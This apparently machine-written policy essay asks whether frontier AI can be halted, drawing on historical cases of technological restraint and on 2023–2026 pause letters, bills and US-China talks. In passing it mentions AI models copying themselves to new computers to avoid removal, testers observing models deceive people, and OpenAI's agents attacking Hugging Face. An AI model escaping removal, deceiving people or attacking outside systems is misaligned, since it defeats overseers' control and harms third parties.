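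He defines a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to develop a model that could, or do either after someone modified it. The largest models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Developers make many copies during training, and a developer could secretly keep one more easily than an outsider could steal one. Even if a company obeyed a government's order to delete a model, the government might have no way to prove the deletion to a rival.

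If the model became public, anyone with a few suitable chips could probably run it. A model that could copy itself to new computers and pay its own costs might be even harder to remove. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he thinks even those measures might fail.

He expects AI companies to become more influential. Their leaders tend to believe in the technology, stand to gain enormously from it, and may use their own models to persuade the public. He calls this influence reversible, presumably because a legislature can turn against an industry without having to recover anything. He thinks dependence is harder to undo because AI will become part of the economy, the armed forces and private life, and because investors are investing large sums on the assumption that models will keep improving.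 Public support may also grow if AI helps cure diseases or people become attached to AI companions, though job losses could reduce it.

Barnett's ratings count against the argument that profit and powerful people make AI impossible to stop, because he considers those forces easier to reverse than the technical changes. But if companies can resist restrictions for long enough to build a model that nobody can recall, losing their influence afterwards will not matter much.

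The ratings are Barnett's own judgement. He gives no method for assigning them, no probabilities, and no indication of how many years "difficult" might mean. His institute's support for a halt may make him more inclined to think the opportunity is closing. Other researchers could reasonably rate several entries differently. Company influence looks less reversible given that Unruh's road lobby had been powerful for most of a century and the electricity companies dominated their regulators for decades. Dependence may be less of an obstacle than its rating suggests, as long as people can keep the models they already have.

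A rating also doesn't measure how much a pathway would hinder a halt. A method that cuts training costs by 10% can't be unlearned any more than one that cuts them by 99%, but a regulator could cope with the first by slightly lowering a threshold. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model is capable enough to start a dangerous chain of further research. He concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. That is a reasonable argument for cheap precautions such as tracking chips, but a weaker one for an immediate halt, which would be expensive even if the point of no return were decades away.

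### How to recognise lock-in

The clearest evidence of lock-in would be a government that seriously tried to stop and failed because of earlier choices. Unruh gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which installed its air traffic guidance systems in the 1950s and 1960s. By about 2000, it had spent nearly two decades and more than $41 billion trying to replace them, but it still relied on the old designs. Poor management may explain part of that failure, so an observer would also need to know why an attempt failed.

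For AI, the equivalent might be a government that banned large training runs, paid for inspectors and prosecuted offenders, but kept finding new runs on chips it had allowed to spread years before. Or a government might stop the training but lift the ban within months because banks that had lent to data centres were failing. That would also be lock-in, though a government willing to rescue the banks could have kept the ban.

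Continued development, however long it lasts, is not evidence of lock-in if the government does not want to stop. The White House has described AI as a race for global dominance, so the absence of an American ban reflects what the administration wants and does not show whether it could impose one. A government that abandons a halt because a rival state refuses to join does not show lock-in either, because the obstacle is the rival's current choice and would disappear if the rival changed its mind.

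Governments could look for signs that a halt was becoming harder before they needed one. Each year, they could estimate what the same six-month stop would cost, how many chips inspectors could not find, and how many chips it would take to train a model of the same ability. They could also rehearse a halt by ordering the largest data centres to suspend training for a week while keeping customers' services running, to test whether inspectors could tell that everyone had obeyed.

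## Other technologies that were restrained despite strong incentives

Many people who think AI cannot be stopped believe more generally that people will eventually build whatever they can. If this is true, the finances and politics of AI hardly matter. The obvious test of this belief is the history of other dangerous or controversial technologies.

### Will people build everything they can?

The belief is sometimes known as Gabor's law, after Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists it among the reasons companies keep working towards AGI. The paper doesn't treat it as decisive, since it also says that regulation shapes technical progress.

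The law that whatever can be built will be built is false if taken literally, because nobody builds useless things. Grace's example is a machine for spreading caviar on roads. A version limited to useful things is hard to test because it sets no deadline. Even if a useful technology has gone unbuilt for a century, a believer can say that someone will build it eventually.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he argues that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology." He reasons that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. Training costs for AI are falling in much this way.

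The conjecture would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or if people could develop an important capability but never did, although research in general continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence while science continued would therefore refute it, but a ban of fifty or even five hundred years would not. Someone can accept the conjecture and still think that governments could halt AI beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive. Bostrom also points out that people who obtain a capability need not use it.

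In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a theory of why something like Gabor's law might be roughly true, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. Different societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those that become richer or stronger expand, and their rivals copy them, submit to them or disappear. This competition pushes everyone towards technologies that bring wealth and power, even if nobody wanted that result. The pattern is easier to see on a large scale, since one country can make an unusual choice for decades while the world as a whole follows a more predictable path.

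The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, kept guns under tight control and did little to improve them. They could do this because Japan was at peace and had few dealings with foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853, and twenty years later Japan was conscripting a modern army.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that political leaders do more to speed up the adoption of new technology when competition between states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. But Milner and Solstad also note that states overwhelmingly use technology invented abroad, so most would have less to copy if the leading states stopped developing it.

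It would be strong evidence against Dafoe's theory if a state under constant threat gave up a decisive technology for generations and did not fall behind its rivals. An agreement that removed competition over one technology would not contradict the theory, because the mechanism it describes works only while rivals compete. The theory therefore gives much stronger support to the premise that no state gains by stopping alone than to the claim that states cannot stop together.

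Some AI companies go further than Dafoe. Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay called "The future of AI is already written." Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. He co-founded a technology company, so both he and Mechanize have commercial interests at stake.

### Eight attempts at restraint

The cases below differ in how much people stood to gain, who stopped, for how long, and what held them to it.

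| Technology | Incentive | Who stopped | How long | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large for a threatened state | Most states that considered building them | Decades | Inspections, export controls, alliances and sometimes force |
| Biological weapons | Modest for states with nuclear weapons | The United States and others, but not the Soviet Union | Since 1969 in the American case | Almost nothing |
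| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Scientific prestige, with large profits later | Molecular biologists | About seven months | Peer pressure |
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Everyone, as far as anyone knows | Since 1997 | National laws and fear of disgrace |
| Heritable gene editing | Small now, possibly large later | Nearly everyone | Since about 2015 | National laws, prison and fear of disgrace |
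| Civilian nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Italy, Germany and, for new reactors, mostly the United States | Decades | Bans, licensing rules and cost |
| Bombing from the air | Small in 1899, very large by 1914 | States that signed a declaration | Five years at first | A promise |
| Submarine attacks without warning | Very large in wartime | States that signed a 1936 protocol | About three years | A promise |

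### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had tested a device the year before. Today there are nine. Kennedy was warning about what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the gap between his numbers and the real ones is only a rough measure of what diplomacy achieved. He may also have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

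Many states have wanted nuclear weapons because they can protect a government from invasion. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, wrote in an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog that states had undertaken or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Of the states that gave up their programmes, South Africa had gone furthest, building six bombs before dismantling them around 1990. Taiwan and South Korea gave up theirs under American pressure.

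Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, international inspectors check that civilian reactors are not supplying weapons programmes. Exporting countries also refuse to sell sensitive equipment, and the United States promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan, so they have less need for nuclear weapons of their own. Some governments have used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea nevertheless left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

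Nuclear nonproliferation is the best evidence that states can forgo a weapon they have strong reasons to want. But the nuclear powers mostly restrained other countries, while a halt on frontier AI would have to restrain the leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads until the world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. They did accept smaller limits on themselves. In 1963 they agreed with Britain to stop testing in the atmosphere, though they continued underground, and the United States went more than thirty years without an explosive test after 1992.

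Ukraine's experience may discourage other governments from giving up a powerful technology. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it, but the invasions still give other governments reason to question such assurances.

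### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States gave up fairly little, because germs are slow, unpredictable weapons that can infect the attacker's own side, and because it could already deter its enemies with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or possessing such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it had no inspectors.

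The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be doing civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

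The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet Union from employing tens of thousands of people on banned weapons work for nearly twenty years. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and there were no inspections to prove them wrong. People who think the AI race is unstoppable can reasonably cite this case against any agreement that relies on trust.

It also counts against them in one respect. The United States kept its side of the bargain without losing the Cold War as a result, because the secret weapons gave the Soviet Union no usable advantage. A country can tolerate being cheated when the cheater gains little. If superintelligence would give its first owner control over every rival, the same amount of cheating could be disastrous.

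### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some feared that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. As far as historians know, everyone complied, though no law required it.

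The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria, and the group advised against a few experiments altogether. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the advice into rules for the scientists it funded. It began relaxing them within three years because the feared accidents had not happened.

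The moratorium on recombinant DNA research was conditional, and it ended when most of the scientists thought they had met the condition. It is a weak precedent for a permanent ban on AI and a better one for a pause that lasts until developers agree on precautions, although the circumstances were easier. A few hundred scientists did nearly all the work, and most of them depended on public grants. Commercial money came after the moratorium ended. Genentech, the first company to make medicines with recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976.

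### Cloning and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Companies have since cloned cattle, pet dogs and polo ponies, and in 2018 a laboratory in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method. Nobody has shown that they cloned a person. Many countries forbid human cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, so laws alone do not explain the restraint. Few people want a clone, and a doctor who produced one would probably lose his career.

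Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, might attract many customers because parents could use it to prevent some inherited diseases and perhaps, one day, to choose other traits. Grace counts genetic manipulation of people as a notable example of restraint because many countries have avoided it without an explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions.

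He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, broke the norm. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not raised the alarm in public. Other researchers condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

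The norm against starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos survived He Jiankui's experiment, since no other laboratory is known to have followed him and his government punished him. But the norm did not prevent the experiment, and the authorities acted only after the edited twins were born. The norm may also weaken as the technique improves. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million for research into editing embryos safely.

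### Nuclear power and CFCs

Nuclear power is a better comparison for AI's commercial side, because governments restricted it after companies had built a large industry. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and the country's last reactors closed within three years. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. In the United States, no reactor whose construction began after 1978 started operating until 2023.

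*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, a research group Katja Grace co-founded, estimates that some countries lose $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year by forgoing nuclear power, with the deaths due to air pollution from burning coal. These estimates are rough. Rick Korzekwa's later summary for AI Impacts, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, puts the annual cost to some countries in the tens of billions of dollars. Korzekwa also reports that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build.

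Restrictions on nuclear power also reinforced themselves. A new technology usually gets cheaper to build as builders gain experience. If each doubling of total capacity cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings cut it nearly in half. According to Korzekwa, nuclear power followed this pattern until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce construction and small experiments with new designs. Reactors then stayed expensive, which gave companies less reason to fight for nuclear power.

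But safety rules were only one cause. Growth in electricity demand also slowed sharply after 1973, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. Meanwhile, France came to generate about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and China is still building many reactors. National decisions had a large effect but did not stop the technology worldwide.

Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, rich countries ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1996, and poorer countries did so by 2010. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined. When scientists detected unexpected emissions in 2018, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. However, manufacturers could sell substitutes, so the treaty threatened particular products more than the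 companies themselves.

### Early limits on bombing and submarines

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. An American delegate had argued against a permanent ban because nobody knew how useful air attacks might become. Governments revived the ban in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia stayed out. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

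At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, Britain, which depended on merchant ships for its food, proposed abolishing submarines. France refused because it saw them as a cheap defence for a weaker navy. A 1936 protocol instead required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it. This was hard because a submarine is easy to destroy on the surface and has no room for prisoners. Germany accepted the rule but abandoned it soon after war began in 1939. The United States, which had also accepted it, ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

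These failures fit Dafoe's theory well. Governments accepted limits while the weapons looked weak or the world was at peace, and broke them when they expected to gain by doing so. States that only promise not to use a weapon still have it ready the day the promise breaks. A halt on AI training would prevent the next system from existing, so a state that broke the halt would still need time to build it, and its rivals might notice.

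### What the collections show

Individual cases prove little if a writer chooses the ones that suit the argument. Three collections try to cover more ground.

Grace lists ten areas in which she guesses that concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed valuable research or use. They include fracking, recreational drugs and much medical research. In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year.

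AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, counting a technology only if someone could have expected substantial value from it but passed it up because of harms to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, and investigate the promising ones. They have published three investigations, covering nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group also lists plausible cases it has not investigated, including airships and genetically modified crops.

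Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts the benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at only $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists prevented most experiments, partly by treating the subject as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. This suggests that a few respected people can restrain a young field, but also that any restraint may end when one of them changes course.

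Korzekwa is most unsure whether anyone who held back could have captured the value. If challenge trials had brought vaccine approval a month sooner, they would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more. This is less of a problem for geoengineering. Even if the benefits were only $1 trillion and the cost was $10 billion, any country that received more than 1% of the benefits would gain by paying for the whole scheme, and several countries probably would receive that much. But most of the benefits would come decades later, and other countries might blame the country responsible for any droughts in the meantime.

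He also explains how regulators can resist such large sums. People blame them for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for rejecting something that would have done good. He thinks an AI regulator might have similar incentives, but isn't sure.

Maas has assembled a much larger list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need further investigation. The list covers delay, restraint and abandonment for any reason. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills in the mistaken belief that Parliament had banned them. The US military cancelled a programme to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s and spent the money on more practical computing. Maas says only a few cases reflect real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. Many of the others show that technologies can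 arrive late, but they don't show that people can stop one they badly want.

The collections are biased towards successful restraint because researchers searched for cases of it, and nobody has made a matching list of equally tempting technologies that people went on to build. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates are genuine, restraint would be normal if there were 200 tempting technologies in total, but rare if there were 20,000. The three collections are also not independent, since Grace and AI Impacts both include nuclear power and geoengineering.

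Maas sees a bias in the other direction, because people remember terrible weapons and broken treaties, while a machine that nobody built leaves at most a file in an archive. Historians may also conclude that an abandoned technology would never have worked, when its developers stopped for another reason. *No True Scotland*, an essay in his series on the history of technology, compares the historical record to what survives a fire. Builders in ancient Peshawar put up wooden towers hundreds of feet high, but lightning burned them down, and nobody now knows what they looked like.

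The essay warns against dismissing every inconvenient case as irrelevant, because a theory that permits this can never be proved wrong. Believers in inevitability do the same if they explain each example of restraint by saying that the incentive must have been weak. The strength of incentives needs to be measured independently, for example by the money at stake or the number of governments that started a programme. By that standard, nuclear weapons clearly refute the claim that strong incentives always win. But nobody can use these lists of cases to estimate the odds that governments will halt AI without knowing how often people faced strong incentives.

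### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI is more widely useful than almost any technology in these collections. In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe distinguish narrow military technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from general-purpose ones, such as electricity and the computer. They consider the military effects of general-purpose technologies arguably more profound, and no government has halted the use of electricity. Maas thinks two features helped past restraint: a long and uncertain path to any benefit, and control by a single institution. AI has neither feature. Developers already sell each model while they work on the next.

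AI investment has also grown. Korzekwa wrote in his 2023 summary that the value at stake in his cases was large compared with annual AI funding, then about $100 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone now expect to invest over seven times that in a year. The cloning and recombinant DNA cases are especially weak guides to AI, because scientists agreed to hold back before there was an industry to object.

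A halt would not have to cover everything called AI. Biologists edit the genes of plants, mice and human patients every day, while nearly all of them refuse to edit embryos that would become babies, so people can restrain one branch of a general-purpose field. The boundary in gene editing is unusually clear, since it is easy to tell whether a doctor has implanted an embryo, but Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

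Finished models are also far easier to copy than reactors or bombs. The general principles of a nuclear weapon have been public for decades, but enriched uranium is scarce and expensive to make, which has done much to slow the spread of the bomb. Someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it. Training a new frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because it takes scarce chips and a large site. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if training continues to require them.

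It also matters how many violations the world could survive. Gene editing rules did not stop one scientist, with serious consequences for three children and their families. Korzekwa fears that a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, in which case a ban as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would still not be enough. This is a strong objection to relying on a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a pause of a few years, which could work even if someone would eventually have broken it.

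Many of these technologies were easier to give up because they had substitutes. The United States still had nuclear weapons when Nixon renounced biological ones, Italy could burn gas instead of using nuclear power, and refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with other chemicals. A halt on training would leave today's models in use. They are a good substitute for slightly better models but a poor one for superintelligence, so people who expect superintelligence soon would feel the loss most.

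In the cases of technological restraint that AI Impacts chose, people held back to avoid harming others. The worst outcome of superintelligence would also kill its builders, which should make restraint easier. Grace compares this to how the whole world avoids eating sand without needing a treaty, because almost everyone knows it is a bad idea.

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who call the AI race unstoppable have not understood that nobody could enjoy the benefits of a machine that killed everyone. It also lists industries that the United States regulates heavily, from drugs to hairdressing. These are weaker evidence that a technology can be halted, because regulation has not stopped Americans from getting new medicines or haircuts.

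The comparison with sand would hold if the danger were certain and visible. The builders of advanced AI disagree about how large the danger is, and many think they can avoid it. The Soviet generals went ahead with germ weapons despite the risk that the germs might infect their own troops, presumably because they thought they could control the germs.

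## Attempts to pause or ban advanced AI since 2023

Since March 2023, campaigners, employees and legislators have repeatedly asked for a halt to frontier AI. The replies are more direct evidence of whether it can be halted than comparisons with nuclear reactors or biological weapons, because they show who refused and sometimes why.

### Open letters

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including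 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month and launched it in July. Some opponents cited rivalry with China from the start. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause because he thought it would "simply benefit China." Other critics, such as Meta's Yann LeCun, objected for a reason that did not depend on China, which was that they thought the danger too remote to justify the delay.

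The episode also showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether developers have paused. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, yet Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. An observer who watched only releases could have concluded that the developers had complied.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though it did not call for a halt to development. That October, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

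In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The heads of the leading AI developers did not sign. The statement set no deadline and named no institution that should act, so nobody had to respond formally. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but private members' bills like his rarely become law without the government's help.

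In July 2026 the appeal came from employees of AI companies, who signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing is a smaller demand than a halt. By September, when Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, OpenAI had paused some of its training. The letter may have contributed to that pause, but OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave managers a more urgent reason to slow down.

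### Two bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has sponsored both of the main American proposals for a compulsory halt. He announced the first, a moratorium on AI data centers, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and called it "a reasonable pause" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas previewed the second, a ban on artificial superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The Standard (2026) described the terms of the second bill when it was introduced.

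| | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 25 March 2026 | 3 September 2026, introduced on 23 and 24 September |
| What would stop | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Training, modifying or fine-tuning systems that took 10^25 operations or more; releasing any that are still unreleased |
| When it would end | When Congress passes an AI safety law | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set safety rules |
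| What would be permanent | Nothing | A ban on superintelligence |
| What could continue | Training in existing data centres | Use of released systems, and work on smaller ones |
| Policy abroad | Limits on chip exports to countries without comparable protections | Agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere |
| Position in early December | Not law | In committee in both chambers |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, which is low by current standards. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days and 100,000 in about three. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice the threshold, so the act's pause would cover smaller systems than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. The head of the new department could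 adjust the threshold each year.

The ban on modifying existing systems would make the pause more disruptive than a stop to new training alone. For example, it might prevent a developer from updating a hospital's model to cover a new drug.

The pause has no fixed length. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it in 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it would regulate. A president who disliked the pause could prolong it by failing to staff the department, or shorten it by hiring quickly and approving weak rules.

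Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a covered system and get approval before releasing it. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. If read broadly, the ban could cover models already on sale, since testers have seen current models deceive people.

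Superintelligence is also difficult to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill, included any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, Astra might have been illegal under the summary's definition. The bill itself, as The Standard describes it, covers only systems that surpass people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

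People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors' summary also proposes a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Because executives could not pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, these penalties are severe enough to change how they weigh potential profits.

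The moratorium on data centres would act more slowly, because developers could keep training on the chips they already had, and more efficient methods would let them build better models for some time. It would be easier to enforce, though, because a construction site is much easier to see than a training run. Its purpose was partly to push Congress to pass a safety law, since the companies could not expand until it did.

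About half a year after first calling for a halt to construction, Sanders proposed 50% public ownership of American AI companies and a $1,000 dividend for every American, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The dividend could work against his other bills, because households that received it would have a new reason to oppose a halt that cut AI companies' profits.

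The documented objection to a compulsory pause is fear of rivals. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a domestic pause without an international agreement. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach."

Neither chamber has voted on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, asked fellow Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the leading proposals were milder. They include safety standards, independent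 evaluations, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies shut down their own systems. Legislators have not agreed on which to pass.

### Trump's reasons for refusing

President Trump has given several reasons for not slowing AI down, and they don't all depend on the same incentives. He most often cites competition with China. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and added that the United States was far ahead and would stay there. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he told CBS in November that if America did not have the technology, China would.

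Trump has also denied the danger. In September he told an audience in Los Angeles by phone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax." He suggested that critics of AI were helping political opponents or China. At the United Nations he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace that month, he replied that all the country needed was a smart president, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). AP reports that he sees the industry as a driver of the stock market.

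In these statements, the president calls the danger a hoax; he does not say that he wants to stop AI but can't. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has reason to reject a halt even without economic or military pressure. The stock market and the race with China may make him readier to call it a hoax, but his public remarks cannot show what formed his opinion.

Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is wrong. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbot services to register with regulators and pass a security assessment. But the rules mostly concern political content and consumer protection. They do not limit how capable a model may be, so he could fairly say that no Chinese law would stop the country's developers from catching up.

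Trump's position softened after the election. He told CBS that the risks were manageable and that "I don't mind guardrails", and said he would work with Democrats, as long as the rules did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* noted that it remained unclear how much regulation he would accept. His Executive Order 14409 still rules out requiring companies to get a license before releasing a model, so he would probably veto the Sanders bill, which requires approval before release.

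### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, and allows for later regulation. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

The accord followed Amodei's call for companies to slow down together, but it set no limit on how fast they could develop AI. An auditor might find that a company had skipped its own safety tests, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop the company's next training run. The accord could help a future halt mainly by teaching auditors how to inspect frontier developers and what those companies try to withhold.

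No public record shows that incentives prevented a stronger accord. The president did not want mandatory limits, and AP reports that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, and several politicians asked the two leaders to discuss limits on AI. Sanders wanted them to agree to ban superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted basic inspections and safety standards. The two governments agreed instead to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

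Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before using the channel, both governments would have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. An AI agent breaking into websites in the other country might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

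Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted two descriptions of the agreement from Bessent, one that people should take part in any military decision that AI makes and another that they should take part before any major military operation. The second would let an autonomous drone choose its own target in a small battle. In 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Xi meets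 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi asked both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has announced any limit on AI training.

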